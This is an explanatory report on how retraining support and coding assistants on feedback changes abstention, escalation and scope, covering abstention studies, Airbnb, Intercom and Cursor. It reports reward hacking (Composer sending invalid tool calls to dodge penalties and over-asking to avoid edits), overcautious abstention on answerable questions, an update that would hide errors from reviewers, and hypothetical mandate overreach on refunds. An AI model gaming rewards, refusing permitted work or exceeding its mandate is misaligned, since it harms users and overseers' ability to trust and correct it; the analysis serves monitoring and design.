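The effect of reasoning can depend on what else is in the prompt. *DECLINECRAFT* (Thakur, Saparov and Ribeiro, 2026) asked 27 models 1,000 questions about the video game Minecraft. For 300 of the questions, the answer appeared only on wiki pages created after the cut-off for the documents the models could search. Thirteen models could run with reasoning on or off. Without access to documents, turning reasoning on significantly reduced correct abstention in eight of the thirteen and significantly raised it in none. Correct abstention fell by an average of 14 percentage points. With retrieved documents, the average barely changed, because a rise among the Qwen3 models offset a fall among the others.

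Thakur and colleagues found no significant link between a model's release date and how often it correctly abstained. *Arctic Questions, Missing Answers* (2026) tested eight recent ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini models on multiple-choice questions about Arctic science. When the correct answer was among the options, ChatGPT 5.6 Terra never abstained, while ChatGPT Astra abstained 63% of the time. Replacing the correct answer with a wrong one raised abstention by only about five percentage points on average. The models therefore differed mainly in how readily they answered, and much less in how well they could tell when they should.

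### Training that rewards abstention

Developers can also reward a model for declining. In *Abstain-R1*, Liang, Zhai and Kang (2026) started from Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a small model that declined only 9.4% of the unanswerable questions in their main test. They fine-tuned it on 4,600 example responses, then trained it with reinforcement learning on a mix of about 70% answerable and 30% unanswerable questions.

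For an answerable question, the model received 1 point for a correct answer, 0 for a wrong one and −1 for "I don't know". For an unanswerable question, "I don't know" was worth 0.3 points, or 1 point if the model also identified what was missing. The researchers then varied parts of this recipe:

| Version | Unanswerable questions declined | Answerable questions declined | Answerable questions answered correctly |
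|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 9.4% | 18.8% | 48.8% |
| Abstain-R1, full recipe | 68.1% | 20.4% | 57.2% |
| Half the penalty for declining an answerable question | 63.9% | 22.8% | 57.1% |
| No penalty for declining an answerable question | 82.4% | 36.2% | 46.1% |
| No unanswerable questions in training | 4.4% | 0.5% | 67.5% |

The last row matters most for scope creep. Without unanswerable questions, the model had no training examples in which declining was right, and it almost stopped declining. It also had the highest accuracy on answerable questions, so an operator who tracked only that number would have picked this version. The shop's training set has the same gap if the correct response to every escalated case is a staff member's answer and never "pass to staff."

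Training can improve how AI models ask for help as well as how they refuse. In *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026) removed, blurred or contradicted key details in 300 programming and database tasks, and gave AI agents a tool for asking a simulated person about them. Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded on 90.7% of the database tasks when it had all the details from the start, but on 39.3% when it had to ask for them. GPT-5.4 fell from 86.0% to 17.3%.

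Trinh and colleagues then trained a 32-billion-parameter model with reinforcement learning to ask better questions. The reward combined the share of the model's questions that addressed a real gap with the share of gaps it resolved, so asking about everything scored badly. The model became better at asking questions and at completing tasks, and the gains carried over between programming and database work.

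### The price of abstention training

The Minecraft benchmark shows that making a model more cautious can lead it to decline many answerable questions. Thakur and colleagues tested two models from a project called Trust-Align, which had used preference optimisation to make them answer only from retrieved documents and otherwise decline. The smaller model's rate of correct abstention was 89.3%, up from 35.7% in the model it was built from. But it attempted only 43.6% of the answerable questions, and the larger one attempted 42.7%. Every setup in the main comparison that wasn't trained specifically to abstain attempted at least 78.7%.

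The Trust-Align models were about as accurate as before on the questions they attempted, so they were also declining questions they would have answered correctly. The test was somewhat unfair to them because it also accepted answers from a model's own memory, which they had learned not to rely on. Even so, a support assistant trained this way could send staff many requests it could have settled itself.

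Abstain-R1 did better, with a correct abstention rate of 87.7% and 73.1% of answerable questions attempted. But much of the improvement in abstention came from the prompt. Thakur and colleagues found that the original Qwen model's correct abstention rate rose from 35.7% with the standard prompt to 75.7% with Abstain-R1's prompt template, so training added only the last 12 percentage points. Comparisons of escalation rates before and after retraining should therefore keep the prompt fixed.

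### Abstention without uncertainty

Ordinary instruction tuning, the stage that teaches a model to follow requests, can also make it abstain too much. Ling, Liu and colleagues (2026) call this abstention inflation in *LLM Abstention Can Be a Prompt Artifact, in Addition to Genuine Uncertainty*. They gave three commercial models logic problems that all had a definite answer, first with only "true" and "false" as options and then with "Unknown" as a third. With the third option, accuracy fell by 19.8 percentage points on average, and the models chose "Unknown" 34.5% of the time.

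When the researchers took the option away again, the models answered about 66% of the abandoned problems correctly. Guessing would give 50%. If the models knew the answer to a share α of these problems and guessed the rest, then

α + (1 − α)/2 = 0.66

which gives α = 0.32. On this estimate, they could have solved about a third of the problems they had declined. The word itself hardly mattered, since an option labelled "Triangular" drew almost as many choices as "Unknown".

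To find where needless abstention comes from, Ling and colleagues compared the raw and instruction-tuned versions of four Gemma 4 models. In the two smallest, tuning increased both accuracy and needless abstention. On one of the two datasets, each percentage point of accuracy gained came with roughly one point of extra abstention. In the two larger models, tuning still improved accuracy but made little difference to abstention.

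Ling and colleagues' explanation is that training examples don't distinguish between reasons for abstaining. An unanswerable problem and one that was merely too hard for the model both end in "Unknown", so the model learns the same thing from both. They did not test this directly, but the same difficulty arises when the shop's logs omit the reasons for handovers. Keeping those handovers in the training set might make the assistant too cautious about small refunds, while replacing them with staff answers could make it too ready to handle large ones.

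Training can make a model more or less willing to hand over cases, depending on what it rewards. Rewarding only correct answers tends to reduce abstention, while rewarding abstention increases it, often causing the model to decline cases it could have handled. If an operator rewards agreement with staff decisions and never rewards a handover, a drop in abstention seems more likely than a rise.

### Escalation rates over repeated updates

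The experiments so far compare a model before and after training. A deployed assistant may go through many updates, and a few studies have followed systems through such a sequence.

*Lifetime-valid decisions by continually evolving AI analysts* (2026) studies an AI analyst that can decide a question or defer. Another component proposes updates to the analyst, and a validator accepts only those it can show will keep the error rate within 5%. Over five accepted updates, the share of deferred decisions fell from 64.3% to 11.9%, and the error rate of every deployed version stayed below the limit. In 25 further runs, about one proposal in four would have broken the limit, and the validator rejected all of these. This is good evidence that deferrals can fall substantially without a loss of accuracy. But a validator that checks only errors would also accept an update that made the analyst decide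 cases it was forbidden to decide, as long as it decided them correctly.

A proposed update can also hide the errors it causes. In *The Harness as the Only Mutable Surface* (2026), a credit-screening agent updates the rules and software around a fixed language model. Reviewers had marked many of its flags as false alarms, so in one run the update process proposed to stop raising one class of flag entirely. On the cases set aside for checking, the change would have removed 287 false alarms but turned 864 correct decisions into wrong ones, mostly by clearing cases that needed a flag. Reviewers looking only at flagged cases would never have seen those errors. The agent's admission check caught them by testing the update on cases with known answers, and rejected it.

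A falling escalation rate is also weak evidence that a system has learned anything. *Curriculum Brain* (2026) describes software that turns school textbook chapters into maps of linked concepts and escalates a chapter if its drafts keep failing quality checks. The escalation rate fell from 84.2% to 8.5% after the developers allowed more attempts per chapter, rewrote one of the checks and changed the model that judges the results. With the number of attempts held equal, the later rate would have been 26.1%. The developers say the drop is not evidence that the system learned anything on its own.

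Of these systems, the Keeta assistant is the most similar to the shop's, because it serves real customers and learns from its own failures. Jiang and colleagues report that the share of conversations with confirmed failures fell from 6.42% to 1.97% over five rounds of retraining, while accuracy on simulated cases rose from 93.0% to 94.1%. Besides the failure with preference optimisation, they found that supervised fine-tuning on a small set of corrections broke down during training, whereas self-distillation kept the assistant working. However, an external language model writes the corrections, so the study does not show what an assistant learns from the people who take over its cases.

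### The missing experiment

A brief search found no experiment that retrains a model on how people resolved the cases it escalated and then measures how often it escalates for each reason. Such an experiment would not be especially hard to run. In the shop's case, researchers could train one copy of the assistant on the staff's answers alone, and a second on the same cases but with "pass to staff, above limit" as the target for large refunds. They would then give both copies the same new requests, some unclear and some above $200, and count how many of each kind reached a person. A third copy, trained only on refunds within the limit, would show whether the assistant grants large refunds itself even when its training data contains no approval of one.

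Liang and colleagues' result from training without unanswerable questions is the best available substitute for the first copy. It makes it plausible that an assistant will hand over less if its training contains no correct handovers. It is a poor guide to the size of the effect, because their training penalised "I don't know" on answerable questions, while a model that imitates staff answers receives no such penalty. The cases also differ because staff provide a correct answer about a $260 refund for the model to learn, while an unanswerable question has none.

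The closest evidence on the second copy comes from DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju, whose fine-tuned model applied its escalation rule to a subject it had not been trained on. This suggests that a shop could teach its limit as an explicit rule, but not that the model would still follow the rule after later rounds of training on approvals.

The substitute tests by DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju, Kirichenko and colleagues, and Liang and colleagues share a larger weakness. In these tests, a model should hold back when it would probably be wrong or when the question has no answer. They include no cases that a model would get right but has no authority to decide, so they cannot show whether an assistant keeps to its mandate as it becomes more accurate.

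## Airbnb's support assistant, retrained on its human agents' corrections

The Keeta assistant learns from corrections written by an external language model, but at Airbnb, the home-rental company, the corrections come from the people who answer customers, as in the shop. *Agent-in-the-Loop* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes a pilot in which an assistant drafted replies, human support agents judged the drafts while serving customers, and the company retrained the assistant on those judgments.

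The assistant consists of three models, all retrained on the human agents' corrections. A retrieval model searches about 10,000 documents, including customer guides, internal policies and past cases. A ranking model picks the most useful passages, and a generation model writes a reply from them.

### One case through the loop

When a customer writes, the system drafts two replies, which may come from different models, and shows them to the support agent in random order. The agent records which draft is better and by how much, then whether they adopted it and why, in their own words. They also score the relevance of the sources used in the drafts. Finally, they identify anything the assistant lacked, such as a policy it failed to find or a good practice that nobody had written down. Each of these steps takes a median of one to two minutes.

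A human expert and a language model then compare the agent's notes with the conversation. They look for contradictions, such as when an agent prefers one draft but uses the other. They also look for omissions, such as a refund amount that the agent gave the customer but left out of the notes.

Next, fixed rules drop examples with poor review scores or weak preferences, and a language model removes examples that follow the prompt badly. In one test, the language model removed 14.3% of the examples for the retrieval and ranking models and 34.5% of those for the generation model. The pipeline then retrains the models, tests them and puts them back into service, where they draft the next replies.

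This loop relies mainly on fine-tuning, one of the four ways a resolved case can return to a system. Airbnb uses agents' preferences to train the generation model to write the kinds of replies they favour. It uses their relevance scores and the content they wrote themselves to train the other two models to find relevant sources.

### What the pilot measured

Forty agents took part. They served customers in the United States through a messaging channel where a reply within hours was acceptable. They annotated more than 5,000 cases, about 11 per agent per day, and stayed about as productive as colleagues who did no annotation. Updates took weeks with the new loop, compared with three months under Airbnb's earlier process, which used spreadsheets and a separate labelling tool.

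Zhao and colleagues compared the original models with versions retrained on each kind of annotation:

| Measure | Original | Retrained on offline annotations | Retrained on live annotations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of relevant documents found in the top 75 | 63.4% | 67.0% | 70.8% |
| Share of the top 8 documents that were relevant | 35.7% | 39.4% | 41.0% |
| Helpfulness score | 0.658 | 0.691 | 0.713 |
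| Citation score | 0.097 | 0.112 | 0.134 |
| Correctness of replies | 0.851 | 0.868 | 0.882 |

The helpfulness score comes from language models that agree with experts about 80% of the time. The citation score is the number of sources that both the model and a person cited, divided by the number that either cited. If the model cites a and b while the person cites a, c and d, the score is 1/4. A score of 0.134 therefore means the model and the person still mostly cited different sources.

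In side-by-side comparisons, people preferred the retrained system's reply in 60.12% of cases and the original system's in 33.32%. Agents' adoption of drafts rose by 4.5%, though the paper does not give the rates before and after.

These are solid gains for a few thousand cases, but only part of them came from the live loop. Retraining on the old offline annotations already produced 40% to 70% of each improvement in the table. The test cases also came from the live loop, which probably favoured the models trained on the same kind of data.

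### Preferred drafts and adopted drafts

Zhao and colleagues also varied which preferences they trained the generation model on. Training on every draft that agents had rated better or significantly better raised helpfulness from 0.694 to 0.766 but lowered the citation score from 0.123 to 0.109. When they kept only drafts the agents had also adopted, helpfulness rose less, to 0.718, but the citation score rose to 0.137.

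The paper doesn't explain the difference, but a likely reason is that an agent can prefer the better-written of two drafts without being willing to send either. Adopting a draft means sending it to a customer, so the agent has more reason to check the information behind it. A company that trained only on preferences could therefore get an assistant that sounds more helpful while its answers increasingly depart from the sources its staff use.

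However, the adoption filter could make the assistant more likely to exceed its mandate. The filter removes drafts that staff thought were wrong, but keeps those that only staff were allowed to send. If a member of the shop's staff sends a draft granting a $260 refund, the filter would keep it as a training example, even though the assistant had no authority to grant the refund.

### What the assistant learned to cover

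In the pilot, a person sent every reply, so the assistant handled no case by itself and its operating boundary could not move. Its coverage could still grow, meaning that it could write drafts agents would use for a wider range of requests. The pilot is therefore good evidence that retraining on people's corrections can improve an assistant, but it is not a case of scope creep.

The missing-knowledge step is the most likely to widen coverage, and it depends heavily on people. In a comparison of about 2,000 cases, reviewers agreed with 76.5% of the missing-knowledge notes that agents made during the conversation, but with only 63.9% of those made afterwards. For the other three steps, the timing made almost no difference. Zhao and colleagues chose not to let a language model create these notes, because the notes require "operational nuance".

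A person therefore starts each extension. Reviewers check that the notes match the conversation and that the listed sources are enough to resolve the customer's issue, but none of the published checks covers whether the assistant should handle the new topic. If an agent at the shop always waived the return deadline for regular customers, they could record the habit as missing knowledge, and it would pass both checks even if the head of support had never approved it.

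None of the pilot's published metrics tracks which kinds of request the assistant started answering after retraining. Correctness comes closest to measuring whether the assistant stays within its mandate, because it includes following company policy. But a reply can state the refund policy accurately and still make a decision that the policy reserves for a person.

Averages can hide such a change. Suppose refunds above $200 make up 8% of the shop's requests, and staff go from adopting 10% of the drafts for these refunds to 60%. Overall adoption rises by four percentage points, as it could if drafts improved slightly for every kind of request. The shop would have to count adoption separately for each kind to tell the difference.

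### What would change without the person

If the shop let such an assistant send its own replies, it could immediately act on everything it had learned to draft, without further retraining. A draft granting a $260 refund commits the shop to nothing until somebody sends it, so staff might see hundreds of such drafts and not consider them a problem. The manager who later turns on automatic replies for "routine refunds" might not know that the assistant had learned to treat $260 as routine.

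Removing the person would also remove the adoption decision, and so the filter that restored the citation score. The company would need another signal, such as whether the customer wrote again. Staff would see only the cases the assistant escalated, whereas agents in the pilot could correct a draft even when the assistant had no reason to doubt it. This would bring back the selective-label problem from the worked model.

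A milder version of this problem could arise even while people still send the replies. To reduce the workload, Zhao and colleagues suggest making feedback optional and asking for it mainly where the models are uncertain or disagree. They propose correcting the resulting bias by giving more weight to cases that were unlikely to receive feedback. This can work if every kind of case has some chance of review, but it can't help with cases that never reach a person.

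Airbnb also has an assistant that resolves customers' problems without a person. *AI Agents Handle 30% of Airbnb Customer Support Tickets* (Willing, 2026) reports that the company trained it on millions of customer interactions. Customers can cancel a reservation or change its dates in the chat, according to a company statement quoted in CXM's *Airbnb's AI Speeds Customer Service, Boosts Profits, Plans for Real World Impact*. In August 2026, CX Dive reported that the assistant resolved nearly 45% of the inquiries that started with it, up from 40% in the first quarter. Morningstar's *Airbnb AI Products Gain Traction, Cut Costs* (2026) reported that Airbnb's AI resolved about 40% of all support issues, up from 33% a quarter earlier. The two series count different things, so Morningstar's lower figure in November does not indicate a decline.

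These reports do not connect the growing share of cases the assistant resolves without people to the pilot, a separate system where Airbnb tested retraining on agents' corrections. They also do not divide the resolved issues by type. Some of the growth could come from new languages, new functions or a different mix of questions, so Airbnb has not shown that the retraining caused it.

### A system in which fixed rules decide the handover

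*Evidence-in-the-Loop* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a customer-service assistant that also learns from staff corrections but leaves less of the decision to hand over to a person to a model. The assistant answers questions for a financial platform on topics such as withdrawals, trading fees and identity checks. A language model reads each message and can flag that the customer needs a person. Ordinary code then decides whether to hand over, using a stored record of the conversation that includes earlier requests for a person and clarifying questions.

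After a handover, the support agent sees the assistant's attempted answer and the sources it considered, and marks what went wrong. The team uses this diagnosis to decide what to change:

- If the right source was present but ranked too low, the case becomes training data for the ranking model.
- If the final model chose badly from good sources, the case can become a preference pair for training that model.
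- If no source covered the question, the case goes to the people who maintain the knowledge base.

The records never rewrite the rules, prompts or knowledge base directly. The team first tests each update on replayed conversations.

Wu and colleagues used 117 preference pairs from earlier failures to train the model that chooses the response. In 53 pairs, the better response asked a clarifying question instead of giving a wrong answer. In another 38, it gave a better answer in place of a wrong one, and in the remaining 26, it gave an answer instead of asking an unnecessary question. With this training, the assistant handled 90.5% of 200 test conversations correctly, up from 86.5%.

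Almost half of these pairs reward withholding an answer, whereas the shop's training set rewards only answers. None of the pairs taught the model when to hand over to a person, because Wu and colleagues leave that mainly to the fixed policy. The experiment also didn't change the model that signals when a person is needed. Retraining could still change which questions the assistant tried to answer, but it had less opportunity to change the handover.

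The arrangement is still weaker than LoMASA's discount limit, which does not depend on the models' output. In Wu and colleagues' system, the policy relies partly on signals from models, so if a later version stopped signalling that a person was needed, handovers could fall without any change to the rules. The policy can also block a handover that the model proposes, which could keep a customer with the assistant for longer. The test score covers whole conversations, including handovers, but Wu and colleagues do not report handover accuracy separately.

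### What vendors do with resolved tickets

A business that buys its support assistant depends on the vendor's choices about training. Intercom, which sells a support assistant called Fin, treats its models' weights differently from each customer's knowledge base. According to *AI model training and fine-tuning* (Doyle, 2025), Intercom trains its models on anonymised conversations between Fin and the public, but not on conversations between a client's human agents and the public. Clients can opt out, and Intercom automatically excludes some, including those whose workspaces are hosted in the EU or Australia.

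A handover could still influence the weights. VentureBeat reports that Intercom trained Fin Apex, the model that writes Fin's answers, using reinforcement learning based on real resolution outcomes. If a handover counts as a failure, training would discourage it even though the human agent's reply never enters the data. Intercom may well reward appropriate handovers too. According to Fin's product page, a newer version, Apex 2.0, can decide that a question needs a human, and it has 8.6% more confirmed resolutions and 16.5% fewer hallucinations than the first version. The page gives no figures on which cases the newer version stopped handing over.

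The human agents' answers go into the knowledge base instead. Intercom's software compares Fin's failed conversations with successful human replies to similar questions and drafts new or revised content. Sher explains in *Use AI-powered content recommendations to improve Fin* that anyone on the client's staff with permission to manage content can accept a draft. Once accepted, snippets (short texts for Fin) are available to it immediately.

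Intercom has changed who usually makes this decision. *Generating Knowledge Center Content from Customer Service Conversations* (Zihna, 2025) describes an earlier version, launched in 2023, that asked the front-line agent to approve a snippet before closing the conversation. By July 2024, agents had accepted only 12% of snippets. Many lacked the time to judge whether an answer should become permanent, and some rejected good material. Better filtering raised the approval rate to 28%. The rate reached 60% after Intercom began waiting for evidence from several conversations and gave the decision to specialists who maintain the assistant. Intercom estimates that the accepted suggestions raised the share of cases Fin resolved by 1.2 percentage points.

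These rejection rates suggest that the reviewers check drafts before approving them. The filters also partly protect the mandate, although Zihna presents them as a way to improve quality. They remove cases that a human agent resolved by taking an action, such as changing customer data, and keep those resolved by giving information. At the shop, such a filter should discard most refund approvals, but it could still keep a general statement such as "we refund damaged lamps up to $300", which a human agent might have written to explain a decision.

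Other vendors describe similar ways of adding to a knowledge base. Re:amaze's *Using Learned Answers to Train Your AI Agent* describes a system that suggests an answer when an escalated conversation is closed. The assistant can use the answer once somebody approves it. Sierra's *Expert Answers* drafts articles from how human agents resolved escalated cases. Sierra says that each draft "can be approved before publication", which leaves open whether a client may skip approval. One of its clients, a digital health company, tested the new articles on part of its traffic and saw resolution rates rise by 4%.

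OpenAI's product for building company assistants, Presence, uses a coding agent called Codex to investigate escalations and propose updates, which the client's team can test and approve. OpenAI (2026) reports that this process cut the handover rate on its own telephone support line by 15 percentage points in 10 days. The client sets the rules for when a person should take over, but OpenAI does not say in the announcement whether Codex may propose changes to those rules. It also does not say which kinds of call stopped reaching a person.

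Staff knowledge can also enter a model's weights through fine-tuning. OpenAI (2025) says that specialists at its internal support desk contribute datasets for this. The desk's assistant began by answering questions and later gained tools for refunds and invoices. Engineers added those tools deliberately, so the expansion looks authorised rather than a side effect of training.

Airbnb's pilot changed model weights using human agents' judgments, and OpenAI's support desk uses data from its specialists for fine-tuning. Intercom, Sierra and Re:amaze instead turn human agents' answers into knowledge-base content. Where the vendors name an approver, that person approves individual pieces of content or updates. None of these documents describes a separate decision about whether the assistant should take on a new topic, though a careful reviewer could still ask that question.

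### Handover rules that a vendor can change

A client can set a firmer boundary in Fin's handover settings. Intercom offers fixed rules, such as handing over any conversation with an order total above a chosen amount. Clients can also write guidelines in ordinary language, which a trained model interprets. *To escalate, or not to escalate, that is the question* (Yarullin, 2025) describes this model, which outputs a decision on whether to hand over, one of eight reasons, and the guideline it applied. Recording when a guideline triggered a handover would help the shop keep mandate escalations out of its training data.

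The model handles about 90% of conversations with more than 98% accuracy and leaves the rest to a larger language model. If it were also 98% accurate on the shop's 80 large refunds a week, the assistant would miss one or two of them. In a randomised comparison with the previous system, the new model significantly increased the share of cases that Fin resolved. Yarullin does not report how often the model missed handovers that a guideline required.

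An update to such a model can change which cases it escalates for many businesses at once. Intercom's *Smarter handling of "don't escalate" routing rules* (2026) announced that Fin would more reliably follow existing guidelines against handing conversations to a person, with no action needed from clients. Clients had written those guidelines, so the update should bring Fin's behaviour closer to its mandate. But a business with a carelessly broad guideline may have relied on Fin sometimes ignoring it. After the update, fewer of its customers would reach a person, even though the business had changed no settings.

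## Cursor's coding assistant, retrained every few hours on user reactions

Intercom's change reached its clients as a single release, but Cursor, a company whose code editor includes an AI assistant, has described updating its model, Composer, several times a day. A programmer asks Composer to fix a bug or add a feature, and it edits their files or asks them a question. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, March 2026) explains how Cursor retrains the model on users' reactions. Cursor announced in August 2026 that SpaceX had bought it, and *Cursor has been officially Grok-ified* (Bonifacic, 2026) reports that the editor is now called Grok Build.

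### From a reaction to a new version

Cursor uses reinforcement learning, with a score, or reward, that depends on how users react to what Composer did.

Each round starts with data from people using the current version, amounting to billions of tokens, the word fragments that language models process. Cursor's software converts these users' reactions into rewards and adjusts the model's weights accordingly. The company then tests the new version, including on its own benchmark, CursorBench, and deploys it if nothing has become significantly worse. The new version goes to people who use Auto, the setting in which Cursor picks the model. Each round takes about five hours.

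Cursor retrains the assistant this often because users' reactions to an older version are a poorer guide to what the current one should change, and training on them is more likely to push a behaviour past the point where it helps.

Cursor has not published the exact reward. Federico Cassano, the research lead for Composer 2, said in Sequoia Capital's May 2026 podcast *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks* that the company looks for signs that a user was "happy or sad" about an answer. In *Continually improving our agent harness*, Heule and Katz describe two measures that Cursor uses to test the software around the model. The reward may resemble these measures. One is the share of the assistant's code that remains in the user's project after a fixed time. The other uses a language model to check the user's next message for signs of satisfaction, such as moving on to another feature, or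 dissatisfaction, such as pasting in an error report. According to Cursor's *Data Use & Privacy Overview*, the company does not train on data from users who have turned on Privacy Mode.

### What the reported gains measure

Jackson and colleagues compared versions of Composer 1.5 by giving them to different users. Retraining increased the persistence of edits by 2.28% and reduced dissatisfied follow-up messages by 3.13% and delays by 10.3%. They report these changes but not the underlying rates.

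The gains in quality are modest, and a larger share of edits can persist just because the model avoids difficult ones. Suppose users keep 90% of Composer's edits on 80 easy requests and 50% of its edits on 20 hard ones, or 82% overall. If Composer asks questions about the hard requests instead of editing, the figure rises to 90%, although its edits are no better. There is no evidence that this explains Cursor's result, but the three measures cannot rule it out because none of them tracks how often Composer made edits.

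An earlier Cursor product shows how much of a gain can come from holding back. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, describe a smaller model, Tab, which suggests the next change while a programmer types. It handles over 400 million requests a day, and each round of deployment and data collection takes 1.5 to 2 hours. After this kind of training, Tab made 21% fewer suggestions, and its acceptance rate was 28% higher. If the 28% is a relative increase, then for the same number of requests the number of accepted suggestions became

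0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01

times what it was before. Users accepted about as many suggestions as they used to and saw far fewer that they didn't want. Cursor intended this, because unwanted suggestions interrupt people's work.

### Two ways to avoid a bad score

Composer's training produced two unintended behaviours. First, Composer learned to send invalid tool calls (instructions to read a file or run a command) on tasks it was likely to fail. Cursor originally discarded any example with an invalid call, so those examples could not lower the model's score. Cursor fixed this by keeping the invalid calls in the data as negative examples.

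This is a form of the selective-label problem, because the model's own behaviour determined which of its failures counted. The shop could cause the same problem by dropping abandoned chats from its training data. Its assistant might then learn to frustrate customers into giving up when their complaints are difficult.

The second behaviour Composer learned was asking a clarifying question when an edit was risky. Part of the reward depended on the edits it made, and it could not lose points for code it hadn't written. Cursor wants questions when a request is ambiguous, but because of a quirk in the reward, the incentive to ask never reversed. Jackson and colleagues write that editing rates fall "precipitously" if nobody intervenes. Cursor changed the reward function to stabilise them.

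The reward alone therefore shrank Composer's operating boundary. The Keeta assistant's boundary also shrank in training, but Keeta's team found the problem before release.

Neither of Composer's failures was scope creep. Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a model that can read and edit files, run commands and search the web. Its mandate is therefore broad and usually covers both editing and asking questions. A clarifying question goes back to the person who made the request, often to get a missing detail, so it isn't a formal escalation. That person may have no more authority over the code than they had already given the assistant.

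### How a reward sets the line between acting and asking

To explain Tab's training, Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain use a simple reward. An accepted suggestion earns 0.75 points, a rejected one loses 0.25, and showing nothing earns 0. If the user will accept a suggestion with probability p, showing it has an expected reward of

0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

The model gets the most reward by showing suggestions with more than a 25% chance of acceptance and showing nothing otherwise. The actual reward is more complicated, partly because it accounts for suggestion length.

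The 25% threshold is implicit in the reward, and training builds it into the model's weights. GitHub's Copilot instead used an explicit threshold, which an engineer can look up. Parth Thakkar found in 2022 that a separate, much simpler model scored each suggestion and the software hid those scoring below 15%.

The same calculation works for an assistant that has to choose between editing and asking. If a question earns a points, editing pays better when p is above 0.25 + a. Suppose the assistant receives 100 requests, 20 at each of five chances that the user will accept its edit: 10%, 20%, 40%, 60% and 90%. These numbers are invented, but they show how far the reward for a question can move the line:

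| Points for asking | Chance above which it edits | Edits | Questions | Rejected edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| +0.25 | 50% | 40 | 60 | 10 |
| 0 | 25% | 60 | 40 | 22 |
| −0.10 | 15% | 80 | 20 | 38 |
| −0.25 | 0% | 100 | 0 | 56 |

A penalty of a tenth of a point per question cuts the number of questions from 40 to 20, although the assistant is no better at any of the tasks. When the penalty for a question is as large as the penalty for a rejected edit, asking never improves the assistant's expected score. Developers could introduce a penalty on questions without meaning to discourage them, for example by rewarding fast answers.

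Composer's faulty reward must have differed from this example, where editing has a higher expected reward than asking once p is high enough. The incentive to ask would never reverse if, for example, the reward were 0 for an edit the user keeps and −1 for one they reject, because asking would then do at least as well as editing, however good the edit. Cursor has not explained what the quirk in its reward was.

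For the shop, giving 0 points for a question would not keep the assistant within the $200 limit. If staff would approve 90% of refunds between $200 and $300, the assistant scores higher by granting them than by asking. A bonus of more than 0.65 for asking would send these refunds to staff, but it would also send staff every small refund with a 90% chance of approval. The reward would have to treat large and small refunds differently to keep the large ones with staff and let the assistant settle the small ones.

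### Which check caught the change

Jackson and colleagues credit "monitoring" for catching the rise in questions and include a chart of Composer's edit percentage over time, so the problem probably showed up in the editing rate in live use.

The release tests might have caught a large drop. Jain's *How we compare model quality in Cursor* describes CursorBench, which uses tasks from the company's own engineers and measures the code's correctness and quality and the model's efficiency and interaction behavior. A model that asks a question and changes nothing should fail a task that requires new code. But Cursor tests every version before deploying it, so the versions that asked too often had presumably passed.

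Frequent releases make a gradual change easy to miss. If each version edited 1% less often than the one before, no comparison between consecutive versions would look alarming. But with a release every five hours, the editing rate would fall by about 28% over the 33 releases in a week. Comparing the latest version with a fixed one from a week earlier would reveal this decline without the very precise test needed to detect a 1% change.

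Cursor also has more specific tests, described in its technical report on Composer 2. One checks how the model handles ambiguous requests, and another checks whether it leaves the code alone when the user has only asked a question. The report describes no test for editing too little, and a model that asked more and edited less might score better on the second test. Jain adds that evaluations on live traffic catch problems that the offline tests miss.

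Cursor doesn't say how it found the broken tool calls. Heule and Katz describe alerts that fire when a tool's errors rise well above their normal level for a given model, which should catch a sudden increase.

A live editing rate can show a rise or a fall, but someone has to see the change as a problem. When Composer stopped editing, it became less useful. If it had started editing where it used to ask, the rate would have risen, and the team might have taken that for progress. Cursor's test for unwanted edits offers some protection against this mistake. The shop would need a similar test that includes refunds above $200.

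### When the user's approval is the reward

Jackson and colleagues argue that reward hacking, where a model earns a high score without doing what its developers wanted, is a bigger risk in live training than in simulation but also harder to hide. A model that cheats in a simulation just gets a higher score, but real users notice when their work isn't getting done, so each hack "essentially becomes a bug report". If the reward captures what users want, a higher reward means a better model.

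This argument is reasonable for failures that annoy users, as both of Composer's would. It is much weaker when the user likes the result. A customer would like a $260 refund, and a programmer may happily keep a change to a file that their company reserves for another team. A reward based on users' reactions would then reinforce the overstep, because the person reacting did not set the limit. Composer avoids much of this problem because the programmer giving the instructions often has authority over the code.

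Users' approval can also mislead developers about quality, as OpenAI found with a ChatGPT update in 2025.

### Other products and later accounts from Cursor

A brief search found no product other than Tab whose developers describe retraining it on user reactions every few hours. The closest is CodeBuddy, a coding assistant from the Chinese company Tencent. *Echo* (Dong, Liang and colleagues, 2026) describes training CodeBuddy's code-completion model on what programmers eventually wrote where the model had made a suggestion. In the published results, which cover five months, the share of suggestions that users accepted rose from 25.7% to 35.7%.

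Some of CodeBuddy's training examples were empty, to teach the model when to suggest nothing. With 50,000 examples, the best mix was one empty example for every ten with code. Too many empty examples biased the model toward suggesting nothing, and Dong and colleagues found that larger datasets needed a smaller share of them. The mix affected how readily the model made suggestions, much as the reward did for Composer. The best mix for acceptance may not be the best for respecting limits, so a team that removed empty examples to improve acceptance could also remove the ones that taught the model to leave something alone.

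Dong and colleagues also warn that a programmer's final code may be a temporary compromise, such as a quick workaround. The model would learn the workaround as if it were the correct answer.

Cursor's later accounts confirm that training kept producing behaviour the company had to correct. During the main training of Composer 2, which used simulated tasks, the model began to leave long passages of reasoning in code comments or to use only the terminal. Cursor monitors for such habits and adds rewards against them when needed. Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5*, from May 2026, describes a model that recovered deleted parts of a program from leftover files instead of rewriting them. The company found this with AI agents that it uses for monitoring.

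The announcement of Composer 2.5 doesn't mention training on live user reactions, and it is unclear whether Cursor's newer Grok models were trained this way. Cursor says the reinforcement learning for one of them, Grok 4.7, ran longer and gave more weight to problems that take many hours.

In the May podcast, Cassano said that Cursor was still shipping a new version every few hours and trying to shorten the interval, but would eventually have to lengthen it as the model took on longer tasks. Jackson and colleagues expect users to return to such tasks only every few hours, which would make their reactions rarer but clearer, because they would be judging finished work. However, an assistant that asks a question ten minutes into a background task might wait hours for the answer, and a reward for finished work would then favour going ahead without the answer.

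## Utah's prescription pilot and who may loosen an escalation rule

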